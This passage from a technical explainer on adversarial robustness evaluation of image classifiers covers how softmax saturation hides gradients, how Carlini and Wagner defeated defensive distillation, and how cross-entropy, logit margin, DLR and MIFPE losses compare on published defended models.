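Barron and colleagues developed the fix for training and did not test attacks, but their experiments show that the first threshold can matter in a real optimisation. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its size. Like a sign step, this gives tiny gradients a large effect. In one task, test accuracy was 61% when the margin reached 16.6, then fell to 23% with standard cross-entropy but rose to 85% with the corrected version. They add that margins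 this large are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

### A saturated image classifier

Some published defences have produced logit margins large enough to hide the gradient. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues on controlling the level sets of neural networks. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy under an l∞ budget of 0.031, first on the original logits and then on the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing the model's predicted labels or weights.

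Yu and colleagues later tested a model from the same paper with almost the same budget and also 100 steps. It labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the margin loss, so an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported almost twice the robust accuracy measured with the margin loss. This model was an extreme case, as the two losses gave results less than three percentage points apart on the other models in the comparison. Cross-entropy losses that rescale the logits at every step also brought this model's robust accuracy down to about 40%.

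### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation began with a defence that appeared to stop attacks almost completely. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted distillation, in which one network learns from the probabilities another produces. Developers had used it to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size and hoped the second would be harder to attack.

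Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit before taking the exponential:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. For their CIFAR-10 network, the average highest probability was 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the 0.1 that ten equal classes would have. Defensive distillation has four steps:

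1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the network's output probabilities, ranks the pixels by how much they help produce the target class, changes the highest-ranked ones and repeats. The attack can change at most 112 pixels, about 14% of an MNIST image. They took 100 images from each dataset and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, making 900 attempts per network. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 95.89% without distillation to 0.45%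 at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Most of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the distillation temperature. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time against a network distilled at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20.

They also measured the average size of the gradients for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and reported that distillation reduced it by factors of more than 10^30. At T = 100, 7,908 images had an average gradient below 10^−40, compared with 8 images without distillation. They ran these calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10^−38, so the format could not represent gradients this small accurately, if at all.

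Papernot and colleagues interpreted the small gradients as a sign of a smoother network, in which an attacker has to change the input more to change the output. They supported this with a formula for how sensitive each probability is to each pixel. A higher temperature does reduce this sensitivity if the logits are fixed. They argued that training would build the lower sensitivity into the weights, so it would remain after the temperature returned to 1, but said that this needed further formal analysis.

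The assumption of fixed logits is the weak point, because training lowers the cross-entropy of the probabilities, which depend on z_i / T. A network trained at T = 100 can therefore reach the same probabilities as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these larger logits by 100, so it saturates. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the logits grow by adding up the absolute values of all ten. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

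A 10^30-fold drop in the gradient is therefore poor evidence that the decision boundary has moved farther from the input. In the linear example, multiplying the logits by 50 shrinks the exact cross-entropy gradient by a factor of more than 10^19, but the nearest boundary stays at an l∞ distance of 0.25.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of an MNIST image that an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The second figure is very close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), so it may reflect attacks that stopped at the limit rather than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

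In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM, which takes a single step using only the sign of each gradient component. With an l∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. Small gradients could not explain this, because FGSM ignores their size. Gradients of exactly zero could, because FGSM would then return the original image. A distilled network misclassifies about 1% of unaltered MNIST digits, so if the count included those digits, an attack that changed nothing would still have a success rate of about 1%. Papernot and McDaniel did not report how many gradients were zero.

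### How a small change to the attack defeated the defence

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST defence at T = 100 to find out why the pixel-ranking attack failed. One of the attack's two versions computed gradients of the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had used this version against distilled networks, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately. It fails because the softmax saturates. To raise the target class's probability p_t, the attacker follows a gradient scaled by p_t(1 − p_t), which is nearly zero at the start because p_t is.

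The other version, published first, uses the logits. It has no softmax to saturate, but Carlini and Wagner found that it fails too. It selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the other logits, in which every logit counts equally. Suppose a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise another class's logit from −40 to −20. That class has almost no probability before or after the change, so the pixel is a good choice. The attack may still reject it because the sum of the other logits has gone up. Distillation makes this error larger because it makes the logits larger.

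Carlini and Wagner went back to the probabilities and divided the logits by T before the softmax:

p̂ = softmax(z / 100)

The division brings the inputs of the softmax back to an ordinary size, so the gradients no longer vanish. It also preserves the order of the logits, so the original network misclassifies any image that the rescaled one does. Two smaller changes affect how the attack ranks pixels. It now subtracts the effect on the other classes from the effect on the target instead of multiplying them, and it considers single pixels instead of pairs, which reduces the computation needed for the search by a factor of 768.

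Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. The same attack on an ordinary network succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added no security. They did not claim that it made the network easier to attack, even though the figures were better for the attacker, because they had adjusted the attack to do well against distilled networks.

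Knowing the temperature was enough to undo the saturation, although Papernot and colleagues had written that even an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. An attacker who uses the logit margin does not need the temperature, because there is no softmax to rescale. The margin compares the target only with its strongest competitor, so it also avoids the older logit attack's fault of counting classes that have no chance of being predicted.

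## What did Carlini and Wagner find when they compared seven loss functions?

Carlini and Wagner wanted attacks strong enough to serve as a benchmark for future defences, so they ran the same search with seven different losses to see which worked best. The search often failed with three losses computed from softmax probabilities but succeeded every time with the other four. Of those four, the logit margin usually produced the adversarial examples closest to the original inputs.

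### The attack step by step

The attack looks for the image closest to x, measured by l2 distance, that the network labels as the target class t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the l2 distance, c is a positive constant and f is the targeted margin loss with a floor:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

The confidence parameter, κ, is the lead in logits that t must reach before f stops decreasing. With κ = 5, f keeps decreasing until t leads by 5, which takes a larger change to the image than κ = 0 does. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main attacks and raised it for examples meant to fool a second network.

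Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker adjusts an unrestricted variable w for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

x′_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler methods. One clips the pixels to the valid range after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The other clips them inside the loss. A pixel that has drifted far above 1 then has a gradient of zero, which gives the search no signal to lower it, even when that would help.

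The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose t and a value of c, and set w so that x′ equals the original image.
2. Compute the logits of x′, then f and the squared distance.
3. Change w by one step of Adam, the optimiser described in the previous section. Return to step 2 until 10,000 steps are complete, keeping the closest image found so far with the label t.
4. Lower c if the search found such an image and raise it if not, then start again.

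In the released program, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), c starts at 0.001 and increases tenfold after each failure until the attack first succeeds. After that, each new c is halfway between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. The program runs nine rounds, or 90,000 gradient steps. The attacker then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values an image file can store. This can undo a very small perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still had the label t.

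Carlini and Wagner used the same f in attacks for two other distance measures. To change as few pixels as possible, they ran the l2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeated this until the attack failed. For the l∞ norm, penalising only the largest change made the search swing back and forth between two pixels. They instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

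A software library's "CW" attack may do much less than this. The version in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, defaults to c = 1 and 50 steps and, according to its documentation, omits the search for c to save time. An image that needs a larger c would then count as robust. "CW" can also mean only the loss, used inside PGD without c.

### What the constant c does

The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows why c needs a search. Its logits are 2x_1, 2x_2 and −x_2 for classes A, B and C, and the input (1, 0.5) belongs to A. Suppose the target is B and κ is 0. The boundary is 0.354 away in l2 distance, and moving a distance d straight towards it reduces the gap between the logits of A and B from 1 to 1 − 2.83d. Until the boundary, the attacker is therefore minimising

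d² + c (1 − 2.83d)

which is lowest at d = 1.41c. With c = 0.1, the search settles at a distance of 0.141 and the label is still A. With c = 0.25, it just reaches the boundary. A larger c leaves the lowest point at the boundary, because f is zero on the far side and moving on only adds distance.

In theory, any sufficiently large c would work, but on a real network a large c makes the first gradient steps follow f almost exclusively, and the search can end at an adversarial example that is farther from the original image than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack with the logit margin rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger changes to the image. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the smallest they could find for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

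### The seven losses

Each of the seven candidates is designed to be zero or negative only when the network outputs t. In the table, p_t is the target's softmax probability, z_t is its logit, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

| Loss | Description | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 1 − (cross-entropy of t), as printed |
| f2 | Hinge on probabilities | max(largest other p − p_t, 0) |
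| f3 | Soft hinge on probabilities | softplus(largest other p − p_t) − log 2 |
| f4 | Shortfall from one half | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) |
| f5 | Log-probability | −log(2p_t − 2), as printed |
| f6 | Hinge on logits | max(largest other z − z_t, 0) |
| f7 | Soft hinge on logits | softplus(largest other z − z_t) − log 2 |

A hinge is a loss that falls steadily and then stays flat. Here it goes flat once the target class t has the highest score. The final attack uses f6 with −κ in place of the zero. The formulas for f1 and f5 cannot be right as printed.

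Carlini and Wagner ran every loss with each of the three methods of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 random instances. They report only the MNIST results, and write that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. These are the results with the tanh variable, as the success rate followed by the mean distance:

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 100%, 2.46 | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 7.76 |
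| f2, hinge on probabilities | 80%, 4.55 | 44%, 3.22 | 18%, 2.93 |
| f3, soft hinge on probabilities | 77%, 4.54 | 44%, 3.47 | 17%, 3.09 |
| f4, shortfall from one half | 86%, 5.01 | 55%, 4.03 | 24%, 3.55 |
| f5, log-probability | 100%, 1.97 | 100%, 3.58 | 100%, 6.42 |
| f6, hinge on logits | 100%, 1.94 | 100%, 3.47 | 100%, 6.03 |
| f7, soft hinge on logits | 100%, 1.96 | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 6.20 |

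The cleanest comparison is between f2 and f6, which apply the same hinge, f2 to probabilities and f6 to logits. With random targets, f2 succeeded on 44% of instances and f6 on 100%. With the hardest targets, the rates were 18% and 100%. Clipping the pixels after each step instead of using the tanh variable raised f2's rate to 74% for random targets and 53% for the hardest, so a bad match with the tanh variable explains only part of the gap.

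The mean distances for f2, f3 and f4 are misleading on their own because they cover only the successful attacks. If a loss fails on the difficult images, its mean comes from the easier ones. With random targets, f2's mean of 3.22 looks better than f6's 3.47. The mean for f2 even falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder, because fewer images remain in the average. Only the mean distances for f1, f5, f6 and f7 can be compared with each other.

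The distances in the table are probably squared. The attack minimises the squared distance, and the table's figures for f6 are fairly close to the squares of the mean l2 distances that Carlini and Wagner reported for the finished attack on MNIST. Those means were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the easiest, random and hardest targets, and their squares are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76. If the table does hold squares, f1's adversarial examples for random targets were about 12% farther from the original than f6's. If the distances are not squared, they were 25% farther.

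The table contradicts the paper's remark that cross-entropy (f1) performed worst. With f1 the attack never failed, and it found much closer adversarial examples than the figures for f2 to f4 suggest those losses would find on a fair sample. The remark also appears in the paper's first version, from 2016, which compared untargeted attacks. In that version, cross-entropy did have the largest mean distance with the tanh variable, 2.03 against 1.11 for f6, but the hinge on probabilities found an adversarial example in only 78% of cases.

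### Logits or just no saturation?

The result for f5 makes it hard to attribute f6's good performance to its use of logits. Carlini and Wagner describe f5 as a loss on the logarithm of the probability, so the attacker computes it from the softmax output. With f5, the mean distance for random targets was 3.58, only 3% above f6's, and the attack never failed.

The soft hinge on logits, f7, points the same way. Write z_r for the largest logit other than the target's. Then

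softplus(z_r − z_t) = −log( exp(z_t) / [exp(z_t) + exp(z_r)] )

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of t in a softmax that includes only t and its strongest competitor. In a network with two classes, f7 therefore equals the targeted cross-entropy minus log 2. With ten classes, it differs only by leaving out the weaker competitors, and its mean distance was 3.53. The results support using losses whose gradient does not vanish when the network is confident in the correct label. Such a loss can use either the logits or the logarithm of the target's probability.

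### Why one c does not suit every loss

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences between the loss functions to the constant c. They made adversarial examples for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, then measured the target class's logit along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary.

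To leave the original image, the attacker needs c times the gradient of f to outweigh the cost of the added distance. If the cost is the plain l2 distance, c must be larger than 1 divided by the size of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner report that the average gradient of f1 was 2^−20, or about one millionth, around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. The search would thus need a c of about a million to start moving, when 2 would be enough at the end. By then distance counts for almost nothing, and the search follows whatever direction lowers f fastest. When they let c range from 10^−10 to 10^10, the average value for f4 was indeed 10^6. (The squared distance costs almost nothing near the original image, so with a small c the search does start to move, but it stalls after a tiny change.)

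A calculation with two classes shows which losses this account fits. Suppose the target starts 13.9 logits behind the correct class, which gives it a probability of about one millionth. The factors that scale the gradients, given in general form in the previous section, are then:

| Loss | Factor at the start | Factor just before the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability (f4) | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
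| Targeted cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hinge on logits (f6) | 1 | 1 |

For f4, the factor grows more than 250,000-fold, so no single c suits the whole search. The same holds for f2 and f3, which also depend directly on the probabilities. But the factor for targeted cross-entropy only halves, so a single c should work nearly as well for it as for the logit margin. The account therefore gives no reason to expect targeted cross-entropy to do badly. Targeted cross-entropy would also have a gradient far larger than 2^−20 around the original image, unless the logits barely respond to the pixels, in which case f6 would have a tiny gradient too.

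The account explains the large distances better than the failures. A greedy search should still end at an image labeled t, yet the search with f2 failed for more than half of the random targets. One possible reason is that a huge c moves the image into a region where the network is confident in some third class. The target's probability is then close to zero, and the gradient vanishes again. Large steps could also push w to values where tanh is flat, which would fit f2's lower success rate with the tanh variable. Carlini and Wagner did not report where the failed searches ended.

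### Two formulas that cannot be right

As printed, f1 falls when the target's probability falls, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. It is already negative at the original image whenever p_t is below 0.37, so the search would not need to change the image, and a 100% success rate would be impossible. The printed f5 cannot be computed for any image because it takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive since p_t cannot exceed 1.

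Carlini and Wagner's first version suggests how the errors arose. Its losses were untargeted and used the probability p_y of the correct class:

f1 = log p_y + 1

f5 = −log(2 − 2p_y)

Both make sense, since they fall as the correct class loses probability. The final version defines the losses for a target class, and its f1 is the old formula with t in place of y and the sign unchanged. The text below the formulas still defines a symbol for the correct class, although none of the formulas uses it any more.

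The obvious repair is to read both losses as −log p_t plus a constant, but this cannot be right for both. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so the two searches would be identical for every c, and the distances for f1 are consistently larger than those for f5. (The released program judges success by the label, so there a constant would not affect the choice of c either.)

Another way to correct the old formulas is to replace p_y with 1 − p_t. This turns f5 into −log(2p_t), which is targeted cross-entropy minus log 2. It turns f1 into log(1 − p_t) + 1, whose gradient is proportional to p_t, so it nearly vanishes at the original image. That agrees with the measured growth from 2^−20 to 2^−1. If this reading is correct, f5, which did nearly as well as the logit margin, was ordinary targeted cross-entropy, and f1 was a different loss, although the paper calls it cross-entropy.

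Readers cannot confirm this from the released code, because the hinge on logits is the only attack loss in Carlini's program. He asks users of the package, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), to supply a network without its softmax. It is therefore unclear what Carlini and Wagner ran as f1 and f5, so the comparison is weak evidence that targeted cross-entropy is a poor attack loss. The misprints do not affect the evidence against f2, f3 and f4.

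### Distilled networks and the limits of the comparison

Carlini and Wagner then tested the finished attacks against defensive distillation, which enlarges the logits until the softmax saturates. They distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a temperature of 100, and all three attacks succeeded on every target for both networks. None of the earlier attacks they tried had found any adversarial examples on these networks.

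At least one of those earlier attacks failed because of its loss. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and a loss such as cross-entropy. On distilled networks this attack stopped without making progress because the gradients had rounded to zero. The attack worked when Carlini and Wagner kept the optimiser and replaced the loss with their own.

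Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As Papernot and colleagues had found, the success rate of the older pixel-ranking attack fell quickly as the temperature rose. But the mean distance that the new l2 attack needed had a correlation of only −0.05 with the temperature, so raising the temperature made adversarial examples harder for the older attack to find without moving them farther from the original images.

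For random targets, distillation raised the mean l2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the l2 attack's results "slightly" worse, which understates the near doubling on CIFAR-10. Still, a distance of 0.60 is small. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it would shift each by less than 3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits of distilled networks by the temperature, which gave attacks a usable gradient. FGSM, which takes one large step, still failed, and they could not explain why. In the first version of their paper, they reported that FGSM's direction often did ten standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only one standard deviation better on a distilled network.

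The networks used to compare the losses were small even by the standards of the time, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output. The CIFAR-10 network had badly overfitted, classifying 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of test images, when the best networks reached 95% on test images. Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, a much larger ImageNet classifier, and made it predict every target class they tried, but they did not report how the seven losses compared on it. They also did not test the losses on networks trained to resist attacks, which tend to be less confident, making their softmax less likely to saturate.

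Carlini and Wagner's explanation also depends on the attack searching for the smallest change. An l∞ PGD attack with a fixed budget has no c to choose and, as the previous section explained, ignores the size of the gradient.

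## Is the logit margin a stronger attack loss than cross-entropy?

A PGD attack usually finds more adversarial examples with the logit margin than with cross-entropy. On models trained to resist attacks, the difference is mostly below three percentage points of robust accuracy. It is far larger on a few models whose softmax saturates. Cross-entropy is the stronger loss on a sizeable minority of models, and some newer losses are stronger than both. Many of these differences depend on the scale of the logits, meaning how far apart they are.

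### What the scale of the logits changes

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted labels or the steps of a PGD attack with the margin loss. It does affect Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, which adds c times the loss to the squared distance. Making the logits ten times as large has the same effect there as making c ten times as large.

For example, on the linear classifier from the earlier sections, with logits 2x_1, 2x_2 and −x_2 for classes A, B and C, the penalty attack with c = 1 reaches the boundary between A and B. If every logit is divided by 10, c = 1 has the same effect as c = 0.1 did earlier, and the search stops well short of the boundary.

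The scale of the logits affects cross-entropy even in PGD, partly because large logits saturate the softmax, as explained above. The scale also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the attack direction, because the gradient of cross-entropy weights the direction towards each wrong class by its probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a logit of 0.5, the strongest rival 0.4 and the other eight classes 0. The rival receives only 16% of the weight given to the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 87%. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy on very large logits gives the same direction as the margin loss, while on very small logits it weights all wrong classes equally.

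### Losses that ignore the scale

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) so that rescaling the logits would have no effect:

DLR = (z_r − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_r is the largest wrong logit, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and is positive once the prediction is wrong. At (1, 0.5) the linear classifier has logits of 2, 1 and −0.5, so the DLR loss is −1/2.5 = −0.4, and multiplying all the logits by 50 does not change it. The formula needs at least three classes.

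The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. Write a for the size of the DLR loss, here 0.4. While the label is correct, the gradient is proportional to

∇z_r − (1 − a) ∇z_y − a ∇z_(3)

The margin loss lowers only the correct logit, while DLR lowers a mixture of the correct logit and the third-largest one, with weight a on the third-largest. Croce and Hein intended this because it favours points where the runner-up is close to the top and the third class is well behind. But when the two leading wrong classes are nearly tied, a is close to 1, and DLR mostly separates those two classes from each other, which does not bring the input nearer to a wrong label. At the decision boundary a is zero, so DLR also lowers only the correct logit.

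For a targeted attack, Croce and Hein change both parts of the fraction:

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − ½ [z_(3) + z_(4)])

The fourth logit prevents a flat loss. When the correct class has the largest logit and the target has the third-largest, the old denominator equals z_y − z_t, so the loss is −1 at every such point and its gradient is zero. Adding the earlier class D, with a logit of 0.5, to the linear example makes D third. With D as the target, the old denominator gives a loss of −1.5/1.5 = −1, and the new one gives −1.5/2 = −0.75, which can change as the input moves.

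Dividing the margin by a difference of logits, as DLR does, also cancels a scale that varies from one input to another. Suppose a model multiplies its logits by a positive factor s(x). The gradient of the margin loss L becomes s∇L + L∇s, while the gradient of DLR has no ∇s term. Since L is negative while the model classifies the input correctly, following the second term moves the input towards a smaller s, which brings the margin closer to zero without bringing the input closer to a boundary.

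MIFPE (minimise the impact of floating-point errors), which Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu introduced in 2023, keeps cross-entropy and rescales its input. Yu and colleagues give the definition as

MIFPE = cross-entropy of z / Δ

where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. The attacker treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient and recalculates it at every step. After the division, the two largest logits always differ by exactly 1. The probability of the correct class therefore cannot exceed 0.73 while the label is correct, and the softmax cannot saturate.

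In T-MIFPE, Yu and colleagues also multiply the logits by a number t*, which they recompute before every step. They choose t* to make the coefficient of ∇z_r − ∇z_y as large as possible, reasoning that this minimizes the effect of a rounding error of a given size. In the linear example, t* is about 1.12, which raises the coefficient only from 0.310 to 0.313. This suggests that T-MIFPE should perform much like MIFPE.

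Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale earlier in the network. The last layer computes each logit from a feature vector and a weight vector for the class. Their attack, SI-PGD, replaces the logit with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplies it by 15 and applies cross-entropy. Rescaling the weights does not change the angles. But the largest cosine does not always belong to the predicted class, because the model also uses the lengths of the weight vectors and an added constant for each class. Their proof that the gradient cannot vanish applies to the cosines before they are multiplied by 15. After multiplication, two classes' scores can differ by up to 30, which is enough for 32-bit arithmetic to lose the correct label's term.

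### Margins on probabilities

Another alternative replaces the logits in the margin with softmax probabilities:

p_r − p_y

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, call this the probability margin loss. It is the untargeted form of the loss f2, which failed on more than half of the random targets in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. Xie and colleagues nevertheless argue for it by splitting its gradient into two familiar parts:

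∇(z_r − z_y) = ∇CE + ∇ log p_r

∇(p_r − p_y) = p_y ∇CE + p_r ∇ log p_r

The first part of each sum is the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, and the second is the gradient of targeted cross-entropy with the strongest rival as the target. The logit margin gives the two parts equal weight. The probability margin weights them by the current probabilities, so the untargeted part gets more weight while the model is confident in the correct class. At the decision boundary, p_y equals p_r, so the gradients of the two margins point in the same direction.

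The other wrong classes therefore matter early in the attack and lose their influence near the boundary. Each one's gradient weight is p_i (p_y − p_r), which shrinks to zero as p_r approaches p_y. MIFPE has a similar effect, since its division evens out the weights of the wrong classes when Δ is large and leaves almost all the weight on the rival when Δ is close to zero.

The next table compares five losses on the linear classifier at the input (1, 0.5). The attacks on the enlarged logits use 32-bit arithmetic and start from the original input, with an l∞ budget of 0.3. The attacks from random starts use the original logits and a budget of 0.6.

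| Loss | Value | Value with logits × 50 | Attack with logits × 50 | Random starts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.37 | About 0 | Fails | None |
| Margin loss | −1 | −50 | Succeeds | 1 in 12 |
| DLR | −0.40 | −0.40 | Succeeds | 1 in 12 |
| MIFPE | 0.37 | 0.37 | Succeeds | None |
| Probability margin | −0.44 | About −1 | Fails | 1 in 12 |

The probability margin fails on the enlarged logits for the same reason as cross-entropy, since it also goes through the softmax.

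The last column shows how cross-entropy can be the stronger loss. The margin loss fails from starts with x_2 below zero because it uses only the direction towards class C, while cross-entropy combines the directions towards B and C, weighted by their probabilities. At equal probability, B's part raises x_2 twice as much as C's part lowers it, so the combined step raises x_2 whenever B has more than half of C's probability. This is true everywhere within the budget, so the attack reaches B from every start. Combining directions can also weaken an attack, as in the example from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, where two wrong classes cancel each other out.

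### What happened on 43 defended models

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 43 published models trained to resist l∞ attacks. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, then halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far when progress slows. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The mean robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Ordinary PGD with the best fixed step size gave means of 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%, respectively.

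On these averages, the margin loss is ahead by about 4.5 points, but five models account for nearly nine tenths of that difference. One CIFAR-10 model, trained without adversarial examples, had a robust accuracy of 86% under cross-entropy and almost zero under the margin loss. The saturated CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues fell from 79% to 40%, an MNIST model fell from 24% to zero, and two more CIFAR-10 models fell by 10 to 12 points. Over the other 38 models, the margin loss was ahead by only about 0.7 points on average.

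Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on at least 14 of the 43 models. On one of these, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was about one percentage point lower under cross-entropy than under the margin loss.

DLR's lead over the margin loss also comes from a few defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, whose developers had reported 66.9% robust accuracy, the attack reduced accuracy to 68% with cross-entropy, 64% with the margin loss and 37% with DLR. DLR also beat the margin loss by about 15 points on two other models. On the remaining 40 models, the margin loss was stronger than DLR by roughly 0.4 points on average. A logit scale that varies between inputs could explain the three exceptions, but Croce and Hein did not test for that. They recommend DLR for its reliability. Across all the versions of PGD they tried, it was never more than 5 points worse than the margin loss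 on any model, and it was up to 21 points better.

On most models, running DLR against several targets in turn helped more than switching from the margin loss to DLR. Croce and Hein compared runs for nine target classes per image with five restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 points, but the untargeted attack did better on most MNIST models.

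Under l2 budgets, the choice of loss hardly mattered. On six models, the results for cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by at most 0.8 points, and cross-entropy was stronger on four of them.

### A later comparison with rescaled cross-entropy

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum on 30 models, using the same step sizes for every loss. The table gives robust accuracy for four of them, with the difference from cross-entropy in brackets. Three are CIFAR-10 models, and the last is a small MNIST network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. MMA training is a defence meant to move the decision boundary farther from the training images.

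| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 (−39.05) | 45.10 (−34.02) | 40.12 (−39.00) |
| Large WRN-70-16 | 67.96 | 66.70 (−1.26) | 66.78 (−1.18) | 65.95 (−2.01) |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 (+0.97) | 48.69 (+1.00) | 47.05 (−0.64) |
| MNIST network | 93.06 | 93.19 (+0.13) | 93.63 (+0.57) | 93.07 (+0.01) |

The first model is the saturated one by Atzmon and colleagues. The second is a much larger network, and its results are typical of the modern CIFAR-10 defences in the comparison. Apart from the saturated model, the comparison includes 14 CIFAR-10 models with an l∞ budget, and on these the margin loss beat cross-entropy by an average of 1.1 points.

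Cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 12 of the 30 models, including all five MNIST networks, but always by less than one point. The margin loss beat DLR on all 30. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's results if their three exceptional models are excluded.

T-MIFPE did better than the margin loss on every model except the saturated one, where it was 0.05 points behind. Yu and colleagues claim that MIFPE and T-MIFPE also beat cross-entropy on every model. For the MNIST network in the last row, they report improvements of 0.18 and 0.19 points, but by the accuracies they report, the two losses are behind cross-entropy by 0.02 and 0.01 points. Those gaps amount to one or two of the 10,000 test images, and they used a single random seed, so the result is best treated as a tie.

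The extra factor t* made little difference, as the linear example suggested. T-MIFPE never beat MIFPE by as much as 0.2 points, and it was slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

Yu and colleagues attribute the success of both losses to smaller rounding errors. That explains the first row, where cross-entropy saturates, but not why T-MIFPE beats the margin loss on the other models, since the margin loss has no softmax and therefore no softmax rounding errors. They also note that the margin loss and DLR discard some of the logits, which better explains the results on the MMA-trained model. On that model, cross-entropy, MIFPE and T-MIFPE, which use all ten logits, all beat the losses that use only two or three. This evidence is indirect because nobody in this comparison varied the number of logits while keeping everything else fixed.

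Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their cosine loss, using 20 steps of PGD on seven CIFAR-10 defences. The margin loss beat DLR on every defence, and beat cross-entropy by 1.3 to 3.9 points. SI-PGD, which uses the cosine loss, beat the margin loss on all seven by 0.2 to 1.2 points. With five restarts, its lead shrank to at most 0.88 points, and to 0.06 on one model.

### Logits that are too flat

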